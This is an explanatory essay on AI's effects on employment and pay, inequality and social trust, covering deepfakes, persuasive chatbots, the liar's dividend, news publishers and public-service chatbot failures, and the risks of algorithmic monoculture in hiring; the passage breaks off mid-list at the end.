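Exposure measures show where AI could be useful, but not which employers have adopted it. Researchers in Denmark can observe adoption more directly because they can link surveys of AI use to official records of jobs and pay.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, used a survey from late 2024 with responses from 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers belonged to 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, journalists, software developers and teachers. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar workers without chatbots, but they had already done so before ChatGPT existed. To remove such differences, Humlum and Vestergaard used a method called difference-in-differences:

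effect = (change among adopters) − (change among non-adopters)

With this method, they found no effect of AI on earnings or working hours up to December 2024, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

Young people's employment fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. Early-career workers' share of employment fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that AI adoption could explain at most 0.14 points of that. They suggest that the wider economy may have caused the decline, or that employers may have stopped hiring because they expected AI to do the work later.

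The method compares adopters with non-adopters, so it can miss the effects of employers acting early. If AI leads all employers in an occupation to cut hiring equally, the method finds no effect. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small, partly because the 11 occupations kept a stable share of total hours and earnings. However, their data end in 2024, and AI use has grown quickly since then.

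Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) extend the evidence to late 2025 in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, and reach a different result. They identified firms that first reported using AI in 2023, estimated each firm's employment trend from 2021 and 2022, and measured how far employment later departed from it. Compared with firms that reported no AI use, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025.

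The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees. Total employment at large adopters stayed on trend, though they moved some of it out of exposed occupations. As in the American payroll data, firms reduced hiring, and the decline was sharper among young, university-educated workers. Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell to about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages did not change.

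The extra year of data explains only part of the disagreement between the two Danish studies, because a 6% gap after two years already exceeds Humlum and Vestergaard's 2% limit. The studies also define adoption differently. Humlum and Vestergaard asked workers whether their employers encouraged chatbots, while Bonin and colleagues used firms' reports of their AI use and followed an early group of adopters. Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the slowdown, since a firm may adopt AI as part of a wider plan to operate with fewer people.

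So far the shrinking firms employ too few people to affect total employment in Denmark. Xinhua's *Danish firms hire fewer workers after adopting AI* (2026) quotes Signe Krogstrup, a governor of the central bank, as saying that "the transformation we expected from AI has begun in Denmark". She thought that people who would otherwise have joined these firms had found work elsewhere, and called the long-term effect highly uncertain.

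### Pay and working conditions

Workers can lose bargaining power without losing their jobs, and their pay or conditions should then get worse. Most of the evidence shows little change in pay. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base salaries followed similar trends in occupations more and less exposed to AI. But their data exclude bonuses, overtime and company shares, which are often a large part of pay in the most exposed jobs.

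*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo Global Management, compares wages in 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, using data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. It estimates that real wage growth declined by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations most exposed to AI, with no effect on employment. The decline was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers, while top earners saw no significant effect. The paper estimates the total loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

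If correct, this finding would be the clearest evidence that AI is already making pay less equal. But it conflicts with the payroll study and both Danish studies, and it compares occupations rather than comparing employers that adopted AI with those that did not. Low-paid Americans had unusually fast wage growth as the pandemic eased, so the later slowdown may not be due to AI.

Lower demand for workers does not necessarily reduce the pay of those who remain. The economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect on pay depends on which tasks a technology takes over. If it removes the easy parts of a job, the remaining work demands more expertise, so fewer people may do it, at higher pay. Pay tends to fall when the technology removes the difficult parts, because more people can then do the job. For example, satellite navigation made it less valuable for taxi drivers to know a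 city's streets by heart.

There is less evidence on working conditions. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 85% of chatbot users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work, and that some had new duties such as checking AI output. This could make jobs more interesting, or it could mean more work for the same pay, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear. Humlum and Vestergaard also consider that workers may accept unchanged pay because chatbots make their jobs more pleasant, or may overestimate how much time they save.

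### Why pay gaps can narrow and widen at once

Several experiments suggest that AI could reduce inequality, because it helps the least skilled workers most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave writing tasks to 453 professionals and let half of them use ChatGPT. Those with access took 40% less time and produced better work, and the gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed.

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced agents became faster and better, while the most experienced worked only slightly faster and their quality declined slightly.

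Both studies compare people who do similar work, but much of the inequality in a country is between occupations. Suppose there are only two occupations, with equal numbers of less and more experienced workers in each:

| Occupation | Pay before AI (less / more experienced) | Pay after AI (less / more experienced) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | $20,000 / $30,000 | $22,000 / $24,000 |
| Engineering | $50,000 / $60,000 | $62,000 / $66,000 |

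The gap between colleagues shrinks from $10,000 to $2,000 in customer support and from $10,000 to $4,000 in engineering. But the gap between the average support worker and the average engineer grows from $30,000 to $41,000. Statisticians express the same point by dividing the variance of pay, a measure of how spread out it is, into two parts:

total variance = average variance within occupations + variance between occupations' average pay

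With pay in thousands of dollars, the total is 25 + 225 = 250 before AI and 2.5 + 420.25 = 422.75 after. Pay becomes more equal within both occupations but much less equal overall.

The experiments also leave out people who never get hired. A trainee may gain more from AI than an expert, but only after finding a job, and an employer might use the assistant to manage with fewer trainees. The findings of the payroll study and the experiments about young workers can therefore both be true. Inequality also depends on who has access to AI. In Denmark, chatbot users were already better paid than non-users before the technology arrived.

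More hopefully, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbot users were more likely than non-users to move into new occupations. The earnings of the users who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, and these users tended to enter better-paid fields. AI might have given them access to expertise they lacked. But people often change occupation because they have found a better-paid job, so AI does not account for the whole increase. There were also too few of these workers to raise average earnings among chatbot users.

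### Wages and wealth

A shift of income from workers to owners is the hardest of the three claims to test with these studies, because they measure jobs and pay but not who receives the profits. If workers say they produce more for the same wage, either they are mistaken or the benefit goes to their employers or to customers. Humlum and Vestergaard could not settle this because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022.

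In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) use a model that combines data on individual households with a task-based account of production. Earlier waves of automation increased both wage and wealth inequality, but they argue that AI could reduce wage inequality because it can displace people with high incomes.

However, Rockall and colleagues identify two reasons why high earners might still end up better off. AI may complement much of their work and make them more productive, and they are better placed to benefit when returns on capital rise. For example, a lawyer who loses some fees to AI may own shares in companies that save money on lawyers, while a receptionist with no savings has no investment gains to offset lost wages.

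Firms' choices increase the effect on wealth. A company saves more by automating an hour of a lawyer's work than an hour of a receptionist's, so it has a stronger reason to adopt AI where wages are high. Wider adoption makes the economy more efficient and raises the income of people who own capital. In this model, people with little wealth are harmed most in relative terms, even if the gap between their wages and a lawyer's narrows.

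The prediction about wages is uncertain because it depends on whether AI mainly helps or replaces highly paid people. In earlier IMF simulations, reported by Computer Weekly, AI complemented high earners' work so strongly that their pay rose more than proportionally and wage inequality increased. In both analyses, wealth inequality rises. Recent hiring data only partly support the idea that AI will narrow the wage gap by lowering pay at the top. Many of the occupations exposed to AI are well paid, but the people doing worse in them are beginners, not senior staff.

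A model of this kind only works out the consequences of its assumptions, so it cannot show that AI has already moved income from workers to owners. The historical support is also weaker than it may appear, because Crafts found that the British labour share rose slightly during Engels' pause. How widely the gains spread will also depend on taxes, who owns shares, and how concentrated the AI industry becomes.

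### Three camps in the debate about jobs

Tawil divides opinion about AI and work into three loose camps:

| Camp | What its members expect | Their main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The alarmed | AI replaces a large part of white-collar labour over roughly a decade | AI keeps improving, employers adopt it quickly, and too few new jobs appear |
| The patient | AI replaces and assists workers over several decades or longer | AI lacks some abilities, makes unpredictable errors, and takes organizations a long time to absorb |
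| The excited | AI creates more work than it eliminates | Jobs shift towards tasks that need people, cheaper production raises spending elsewhere, and new businesses hire |

The alarmed describe the most severe harm. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. The excited include the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks markets will create enough work by themselves, and economists such as Autor, who think good outcomes are possible but depend on policy. Tawil also puts Brynjolfsson in this more cautious group, although the alarmed cite his payroll study.

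Tawil places Narayanan and Kapoor among the patient, alongside Acemoglu. Some in this camp think generative AI is of little use to most workers, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to transform the economy slowly. Many of the patient still expect certain jobs, such as customer service, to decline significantly within fifteen years. Tawil considers this fully consistent with the normal-technology view, since earlier technologies eliminated the jobs of elevator operators and typists.

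In the terms of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the alarmed expect a large displacement effect and few new tasks. The excited expect higher productivity and new tasks to outweigh displacement. The patient mainly make a claim about speed, which does not determine whether workers end up better or worse off.

The evidence on speed is mixed. Tawil cites a test by OpenAI in which experts judged GPT-5.4's work at least as good as a professional's in 83% of comparisons. In another test, the best system in March 2026 completed only about 4% of longer freelance projects to a human standard. Developers have since released several stronger models, so both figures are out of date.

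In Denmark, the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, but about half of the adopters said AI had not yet been profitable. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that firms need time to reorganize before they benefit.

### Whether gradual change weakens the worry

If AI changes the economy over decades, its effect on wages should be easier to manage. In the example with 100 tasks, output had to rise by 20% to keep the average wage from falling. If automation takes 5 years, this requires extra growth of about 3.7% a year, which few countries could achieve. Over 30 years, it requires only about 0.6% a year. A slower change also gives people time to retire from shrinking occupations or avoid training for them.

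Slower change makes less difference to the division of income. The labour share falls from 60% to 50% whether automation takes 5 years or 30, unless enough new tasks appear in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor expect new tasks, predicting that a growing proportion of people's work will consist of controlling AI. The Danish survey found that some workers already check its output and fit it into their employers' routines. If such work becomes plentiful and pays well, it will reduce the inequality Narayanan and Kapoor worry about. To support their pessimism, they therefore need something other than slow diffusion, such as evidence that the new jobs will be few or badly paid.

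Their worry about job losses in specific occupations is easier to defend, because a change that takes decades to spread across a country can reach a particular office in a month. Tawil cites research on American telephone operators in the 1930s and on factory workers who faced Chinese competition. Many who lost their jobs struggled to find others, and their lives were worse as a result. If an occupation shrinks only as fast as its members retire, employers need not dismiss anyone, but young people can no longer enter it. The recent fall in hiring resembles this process, and it is easy to overlook because employers don't announce the jobs they did not fill.

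Time also helps only if governments use it well. Those who urge patience tend to favour better data and limited improvements to social programmes in the meantime. Tawil recommends trials of retraining and of wage insurance, which gives money to displaced workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. Research suggests wage insurance raised the long-term earnings of workers who had lost jobs to foreign trade. Retraining has a poorer record. The benefits of one important American programme faded, partly because the skills it taught became obsolete.

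Narayanan gave individuals more encouraging advice in his 2026 lecture. He said that people who expect AI to replace them may try to build wealth before their skills lose value, but that he sees AI as greatly amplifying human potential. He therefore thinks now is the best time to develop abilities that complement it, including judgement and taste. This may be good advice for a student or a software engineer, but if AI mostly amplifies people who already have judgement and experience, it could also widen the gap between them and everyone else. The payroll study provides slight evidence of this, since employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

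## Erosion of social trust

Social trust usually means the belief that most other people are honest and reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor include its erosion among their systemic harms but do not define it. Discussions of AI and trust tend to mix four things:

- trust in other people, including strangers
- trust in evidence, such as photographs, recordings and documents
- trust in the press
- trust in public institutions, such as courts, hospitals and city governments

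Trust in evidence, in the press and in other people can change separately. A person who stops believing videos on social media may come to rely more on a familiar newspaper. Most research on AI and trust concerns evidence and the press, and very little of it measures whether people trust one another.

AI can also lead people to believe false things or reject true ones. For example, a voter might believe a fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe, or dismiss a genuine recording as fake. A warning that many recordings are fake might prevent the first mistake but encourage the second.

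### Deepfakes in elections

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, recording or video made with AI. Before the 2024 elections, many observers feared that deepfakes would mislead voters on a large scale. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the world's most severe short-term risk, and said AI was amplifying them.

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted that no such wave would come. They later checked this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, reviewing every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections worldwide. They judged whether the people behind each case intended to deceive anyone, and estimated what the deceptive content would have cost to make without AI.

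In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters, and journalists in Venezuela used AI avatars to avoid government retaliation. The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams, but a video editor, voice actor or Photoshop expert could have made something similar in each case without AI for a few hundred dollars at most.

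Many people deceived voters without using AI. In India, for example, someone cut the word "not" from a video of the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, which recorded misinformation about the US election, found such "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI-generated content.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and they accept crude evidence for them. People on the other side are very hard to convince, however realistic the fake looks. AI makes false claims easier to produce but doesn't make it easier to reach an audience, so the extra fakes mostly compete for the attention of the same partisans.

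PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* supports their conclusion about the United States. The best-known deepfake of the campaign was a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to ask people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Its maker said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1. The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. According to Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School, AI did not drive the two major false stories in the last weeks before the election, about people eating pets and about government aid after two hurricanes.

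*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers a different explanation for why deceptive deepfakes were rare in 2024. Influencers, political consultants and other creators often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote someone, to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. If this is right, deceptive deepfakes were rare partly because of laws and social norms, and they could become more common if creators stopped fearing the consequences. Kapoor and Narayanan's account is more reassuring, since better tools do not create more demand.

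The database contains only cases that someone noticed, so it would miss a fake that fooled everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that it may have many gaps, though a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, had only 133 entries over a longer period. They studied intentions and costs, not effects on voters. Daniel Schiff, a political scientist who studies deepfakes, told PolitiFact that some had seemed quite effective at stirring up "partisan animus". Even a voter who isn't fooled by a cruel fake may come to think worse of the other side, which is closer to a loss of trust in other people than to misinformation.

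Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 guide cites the same 78 cases, so their evidence on elections stops at 2024. It does not cover the 2026 elections, including the US midterms, when campaigns had much better tools. Those elections are a good test of their explanation, because if demand is the real limit, better tools should have made little difference.

### Chatbots that argue with voters

The comparison with a Photoshop expert works for a single image but less well for conversation, because no campaign can afford to hire a well-informed person to argue with every voter.

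Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing an issue with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted about nine minutes on average. Participants ended up an average of 9.4 points closer to the model's assigned position than people who had no such conversation. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would produce a shift of 15.9 points, and 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants in one of the experiments still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

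Most of the persuasive effect came from facts, or claims that looked like facts. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Instructing a model to give many facts and much evidence raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, but it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate. With that instruction, 62% of the claims from one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

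The false claims seem to have been a by-product. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*).

Rand, Hause Lin and others also ran experiments around real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they recruited 2,306 US citizens and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The chatbots raised support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and about a third of that gain remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points in experiments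 with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction*, 2026).

For comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. But *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such comparisons are indirect, because the advertising figures come from earlier experiments with different participants.

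These results are a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's account of demand, since the chatbots had their largest effects on people who started out opposed. But that account is about misinformation, which doesn't include changing voters' minds with accurate arguments, and 81% of the claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were accurate.

The experiments also do not show that chatbots can decide elections. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and participants in the election studies knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a survey, few people may want to spend nine minutes discussing politics with a chatbot, and those who do will also hear from the other side.

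All of these experiments measured opinions about policies or candidates, not trust. But if campaigns ran persuasive chatbots under false names on social media, users might reasonably become more suspicious of every stranger who wanted to argue with them.

### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gains by dismissing authentic evidence as fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term in a 2019 article about deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it one of the real dangers of AI-generated media, separate from political misinformation, because the liar can benefit without producing a fake, as long as the public knows that fakes exist.

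The tactic is older than today's AI tools. After police used violence in Catalonia in 2017, the Spanish foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos" of the events. In Gabon, the government released a video in which the president appeared healthy, and an allegation that it was a deepfake helped provoke a failed military coup.

A simple calculation shows why the tactic can work on people who reason well. Suppose a politician stands accused of taking a bribe, and an observer thinks guilt and innocence equally likely. If the politician is guilty, there is a 50% chance that someone filmed the bribe. Separately, there is a chance f that someone has made a fake clip of it, whether or not the politician is guilty. A clip then exists with probability 0.5 + 0.5f if the politician is guilty, because a fake may appear even when nobody filmed the real event. If the politician is innocent,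 a clip exists with probability f. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, the observer's belief in guilt after learning that a clip exists should be

P(guilty | clip) = (0.5 + 0.5f) / (0.5 + 1.5f)

When fakes are rare and f is 1%, this is 0.505 / 0.515, or 98%. If f rises to 30%, it falls to 0.65 / 0.95, or 68%, and a clip that nearly proved guilt before now leaves a lot of doubt.

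Imagine 1,000 guilty politicians and 1,000 innocent ones. With f at 1%, there are clips of 505 guilty politicians and 10 innocent ones. With f at 30%, there are clips of 650 guilty politicians and 300 innocent ones. Averaging over politicians with and without clips gives the effect on each group:

| Observer's belief in guilt | Fakes appear 1% of the time | Fakes appear 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
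| If a clip exists | 98% | 68% |
| If no clip exists | 33% | 33% |
| Average for guilty politicians | 66% | 56% |
| Average for innocent politicians | 34% | 44% |

Guilty politicians gain 10 percentage points, and innocent ones lose the same amount. In both cases, the observer has correctly adjusted to evidence that has become less informative.

But the observer can also be wrong about how common fakes are. An observer who believes the rate is 30% when it is 1% will give a clip 68% credence when it deserves 98%. Alarming claims about deepfakes could therefore increase the liar's dividend even if hardly anyone makes deepfakes. Kapoor and Narayanan's finding about 2024 can also help counter this, since real recordings are harder to dismiss when people know how few deceptive fakes circulate.

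Checking evidence also helps. Suppose experts can detect nine out of ten fakes and never reject a genuine clip. With f at 30%, only 3% of politicians would face a fake that passes the check, and a clip that passed would justify about 94% confidence in guilt. But the public would have to trust the experts, so trust in evidence would come to depend on trust in institutions.

### Experiments on false denials

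In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling true stories misinformation. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned, from text or video, about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some then read a denial, written by the researchers for the politician, that falsely called the story misinformation. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response from the politician.

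False denials increased support for politicians when the reports against them were written. In the first experiment, 44% of participants who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a false denial. Over four experiments, support rose by an average of 0.17 standard deviations with the denial about uncertainty and 0.21 with the one about opponents. Psychologists would call these effects small to medium. Even supporters of the rival party became somewhat less hostile.

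Falsely calling a real video fake helped politicians in only one of four tests, when they blamed their opponents in an experiment shortly after the 2022 midterm elections. The liar's dividend was therefore larger for text, although the idea arose from worries about fake video. This may have changed, because the experiments ended before tools for making realistic video reached the general public. People who have seen many convincing fakes may be more willing to doubt a genuine clip.

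Schiff and colleagues measured support for the politician separately from belief in the story. In their earlier experiments, false denials had no clear effect on belief. In the last experiment, they asked more precisely whether the politician "really said" the words. The share who believed it fell from 44% when the politician did not respond to about 35% after a false denial. Some participants may therefore have doubted the evidence, while others believed it and supported the politician anyway. The calculation with the clips describes only those who doubted the evidence.

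A false denial had no significant effect on trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was already low, with between 23% and 33% of participants in the comparison groups saying they trusted the media. It was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false denial than after an apology, but this may be because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. One lie about one story does not seem to make people trust the media less, but Schiff and colleagues leave open whether years of such lies would.

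It is also unclear how much of the liar's dividend is new. Politicians who called a story misinformation gained more support than those who apologized, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it, which politicians have always been able to do. In one experiment, a fact-check after the false claim of misinformation removed the gain in support, so the risk also depends on the health of fact-checking organizations.

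### Lost readers and income for the press

News publishers earn money mainly from advertising and subscriptions, and both depend on people visiting their sites. When an AI system answers a question using a publisher's article, the reader may have no reason to visit. If enough readers stay away, the publisher earns less and employs fewer reporters to find out whether a politician took a bribe or whether a clip is real. This harm to trust is indirect and would occur even if every AI answer were correct.

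Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) provides data on the first step. In March 2025, 900 American adults let researchers track their browsing, which included 68,879 Google searches. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary above the usual results. When a page had a summary, users clicked on a source cited in it in 1% of visits and on an ordinary result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

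Pew observed people's searches without randomly assigning which ones showed AI summaries, so the difference may not all be due to AI. Google showed summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who types a newspaper's name probably wants to visit the site, while someone who asks how tall a mountain is may want only a number.

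Users clicked on a result or cited source in about 9% of visits with a summary, compared with 15% without, or 40% less often. Only 18% of searches had a summary, so if the summaries caused the whole difference, they reduced total clicks by roughly 7%. This modest loss would grow to 40% if Google put a summary on every page and users behaved in the same way.

Some publishers report larger losses. The Financial Times said its search traffic had fallen by 25% to 30%, according to the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). This self-reported figure does not separate the effect of AI summaries from other causes.

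Licensing deals, in which AI companies pay some publishers for permission to use their articles, could replace some of the income. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the newspaper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million over five years. Small local newspapers have much less to offer and less power to negotiate, so licensing may help the publishers that need it least. Licensing also makes the press depend on companies it ought to investigate. The EBU and BBC complain that AI assistants still widely use news content without permission.

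The press was in financial decline before AI began to affect it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their article on deepfakes that journalism's revenues had fallen drastically over two decades, mainly because readers and advertisers moved to social media and other websites. This fits their description of AI as an amplifier, since a publisher that has already lost most of its advertising may not survive losing a tenth of its readers to AI.

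### Errors in AI answers about the news

Publishers may also lose their reputations if AI systems misreport their work. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organized a test for such misreporting with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 questions about the news, and told them to use the broadcasters' own reporting where possible. Journalists then assessed 2,709 answers.

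They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing. In 31% of answers, the assistant gave no source or cited one that did not support the claim. 20% had significant inaccuracies. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as Radio France's reporting and linked to a video from a British newspaper.

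The 45% figure is partly due to Gemini, whose answers had significant problems 76% of the time, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three assistants. The reviewers also worked for organizations with an interest in the result, and they did not compare the assistants with human journalists or ordinary search results. AI assistants were already improving by mid-2025, when the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own tests had fallen to 37%, from 51% in an earlier round. They have improved a lot since then.

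The audit measured the quality of answers. The EBU and BBC cite a separate survey for evidence about trust, in which 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. A broadcaster could thus lose trust through a mistake it did not make. But people are often poor at predicting how they will react, and most readers would never notice the error.

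The same survey found that just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries. The immediate danger for these people is that they trust AI too much. If they later discovered how often the summaries were wrong, they might blame the AI company, the broadcaster or both.

### Public services that fail

Governments can lose trust by using AI badly. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, reported that the chatbot's answers wrongly stated that employers could take a share of their workers' tips and that landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both practices are illegal.

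An error on an official website does more damage than the same error elsewhere, because people have good reason to believe what a city tells them about its own laws. A restaurant owner who followed incorrect advice from the site could be penalized by the same government that gave it. The owner might conclude that the city is incompetent or unfair, and then doubt its advice on other subjects, such as vaccines or taxes.

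A failed system could plausibly damage legitimacy in this way, but the New York case does not show that it did. The Markup tested the chatbot's answers and did not measure residents' opinion of the city. Many New Yorkers probably never used the chatbot or heard about it. Any loss of trust might also have been deserved, since the city had published a legal guide that gave wrong answers about the law.

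Another example comes from hospitals. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a tool from the company Epic that was supposed to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone already suspected an infection.

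Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt AI, but it also shows how failure can destroy trust in good evidence. A doctor who has seen many false alarms has reason to ignore the next alarm, even if it is correct. The false alarms make correct ones less useful, as fake video clips do to real ones.

Both failures also complicate Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that organizations will test AI systems carefully before relying on them. Their argument concerns the most consequential decisions, and a city website's chatbot may have seemed too minor to need much testing. If officials judge each system by the damage one wrong answer can do, they may overlook the way many small failures erode the public's confidence in them.

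### Whether the decline began before AI

Trust in the United States was falling long before chatbots existed. In the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, 46% of adults said in 1972 that they could trust most people. By 2018, about a third did. Gallup's polls show a steeper fall in trust in the press. In 1972, 68% of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. By 2016, 32% did.

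Trust in the press has not fallen faster since ChatGPT's release in November 2022 than it did in the years just before. It recovered to 45% in 2018, then fell by 11 points in four years, to 34% in 2022. Over the next three years it fell by another six points, to 28%. AI may have contributed to the later decline, but a new low in a single year is weak evidence of that, because the older causes persist. Kapoor and Narayanan blame political polarization for much of the public's mistrust of the media.

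AI's contribution is also hard to isolate, for the same reason that harm is hard to attribute to social media. Almost everyone now encounters AI-generated content, so researchers have no obvious unaffected group to use as a comparison. Experiments can show that a particular lie or chatbot has an effect over minutes or weeks, but not what happens to a society over ten years.

A fall in trust is not always harmful. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued that we should aim to trust people and institutions that are trustworthy and withhold trust from the rest. By this standard, someone who stops believing anonymous video clips because fakes have become common is adjusting sensibly, and the Britons who completely trust AI summaries ought to trust them less. In the 1970s, many people may have trusted newspapers and governments more than they deserved.

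The harm Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind is clearest when people can no longer tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Suppose a newspaper is right 95% of the time and a website 50% of the time. A reader who used to believe the newspaper but now doubts both equally is worse off, while a reader who has stopped believing the website is better off. Both would tell a pollster that they trust the media less than before.

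## The same model making decisions about many people

Algorithmic monoculture is the reliance of many decision makers on the same or similar models. It can cause every system to reject or fail the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), a paper about systems that share training data or models, introduced the term "outcome homogenization" for this result.

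For example, employer after employer rejected a job seeker named Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) cite this story, from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, which defends monoculture against most objections.

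Researchers other than Narayanan and Kapoor, mostly computer scientists, economists and philosophers, carried out the main studies of monoculture, generally without discussing whether AI is a normal technology.

### Why equal error rates can hide the harm

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 30% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%. If they share one model, it is 30%. The table shows what happens to 1,000 qualified people who apply to all three:

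| Wrongful rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if employers share a model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 343 | 700 |
| One | 441 | 0 |
| Two | 189 | 0 |
| Three | 27 | 300 |

The employers make 900 wrongful rejections in both cases, and each employer's error rate is still 30%. An auditor who checked the employers one at a time would see no difference.

Ordinary bias is a difference in how groups are treated. If half of the 1,000 applicants are women and the shared model wrongly rejects 150 women and 150 men, it is equally accurate for both sexes, but every employer that uses it still rejects the same 300 people. Conversely, three employers might each reject more women than men but reject different women, so that most women receive at least one offer.

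Bommasani and colleagues measure homogenization by comparing the observed rate of failure everywhere with the rate that independent errors would produce:

H = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

In the example, H is 0.027 / 0.027 = 1 when errors are independent and 0.3 / 0.027 ≈ 11 when the employers share a model. If all three employers wrongly rejected the same 10% of applicants but otherwise made different mistakes, H would be about 3.7.

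The ratio can rise even when fewer people are harmed. If the shared model wrongly rejected only 5% of qualified applicants, H would be 0.05 / 0.05³ = 400, though the number of people with no offer would fall from 300 to 50. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a measure that reveals homogenization even among accurate systems, so H is most informative alongside the share of people whom every system fails.

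### How a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Monoculture can also harm employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, using a model with these assumptions:

1. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of candidates, and each candidate would be worth the same to either firm.
2. Neither firm knows what the candidates are worth, so each relies on an imperfect ranking.
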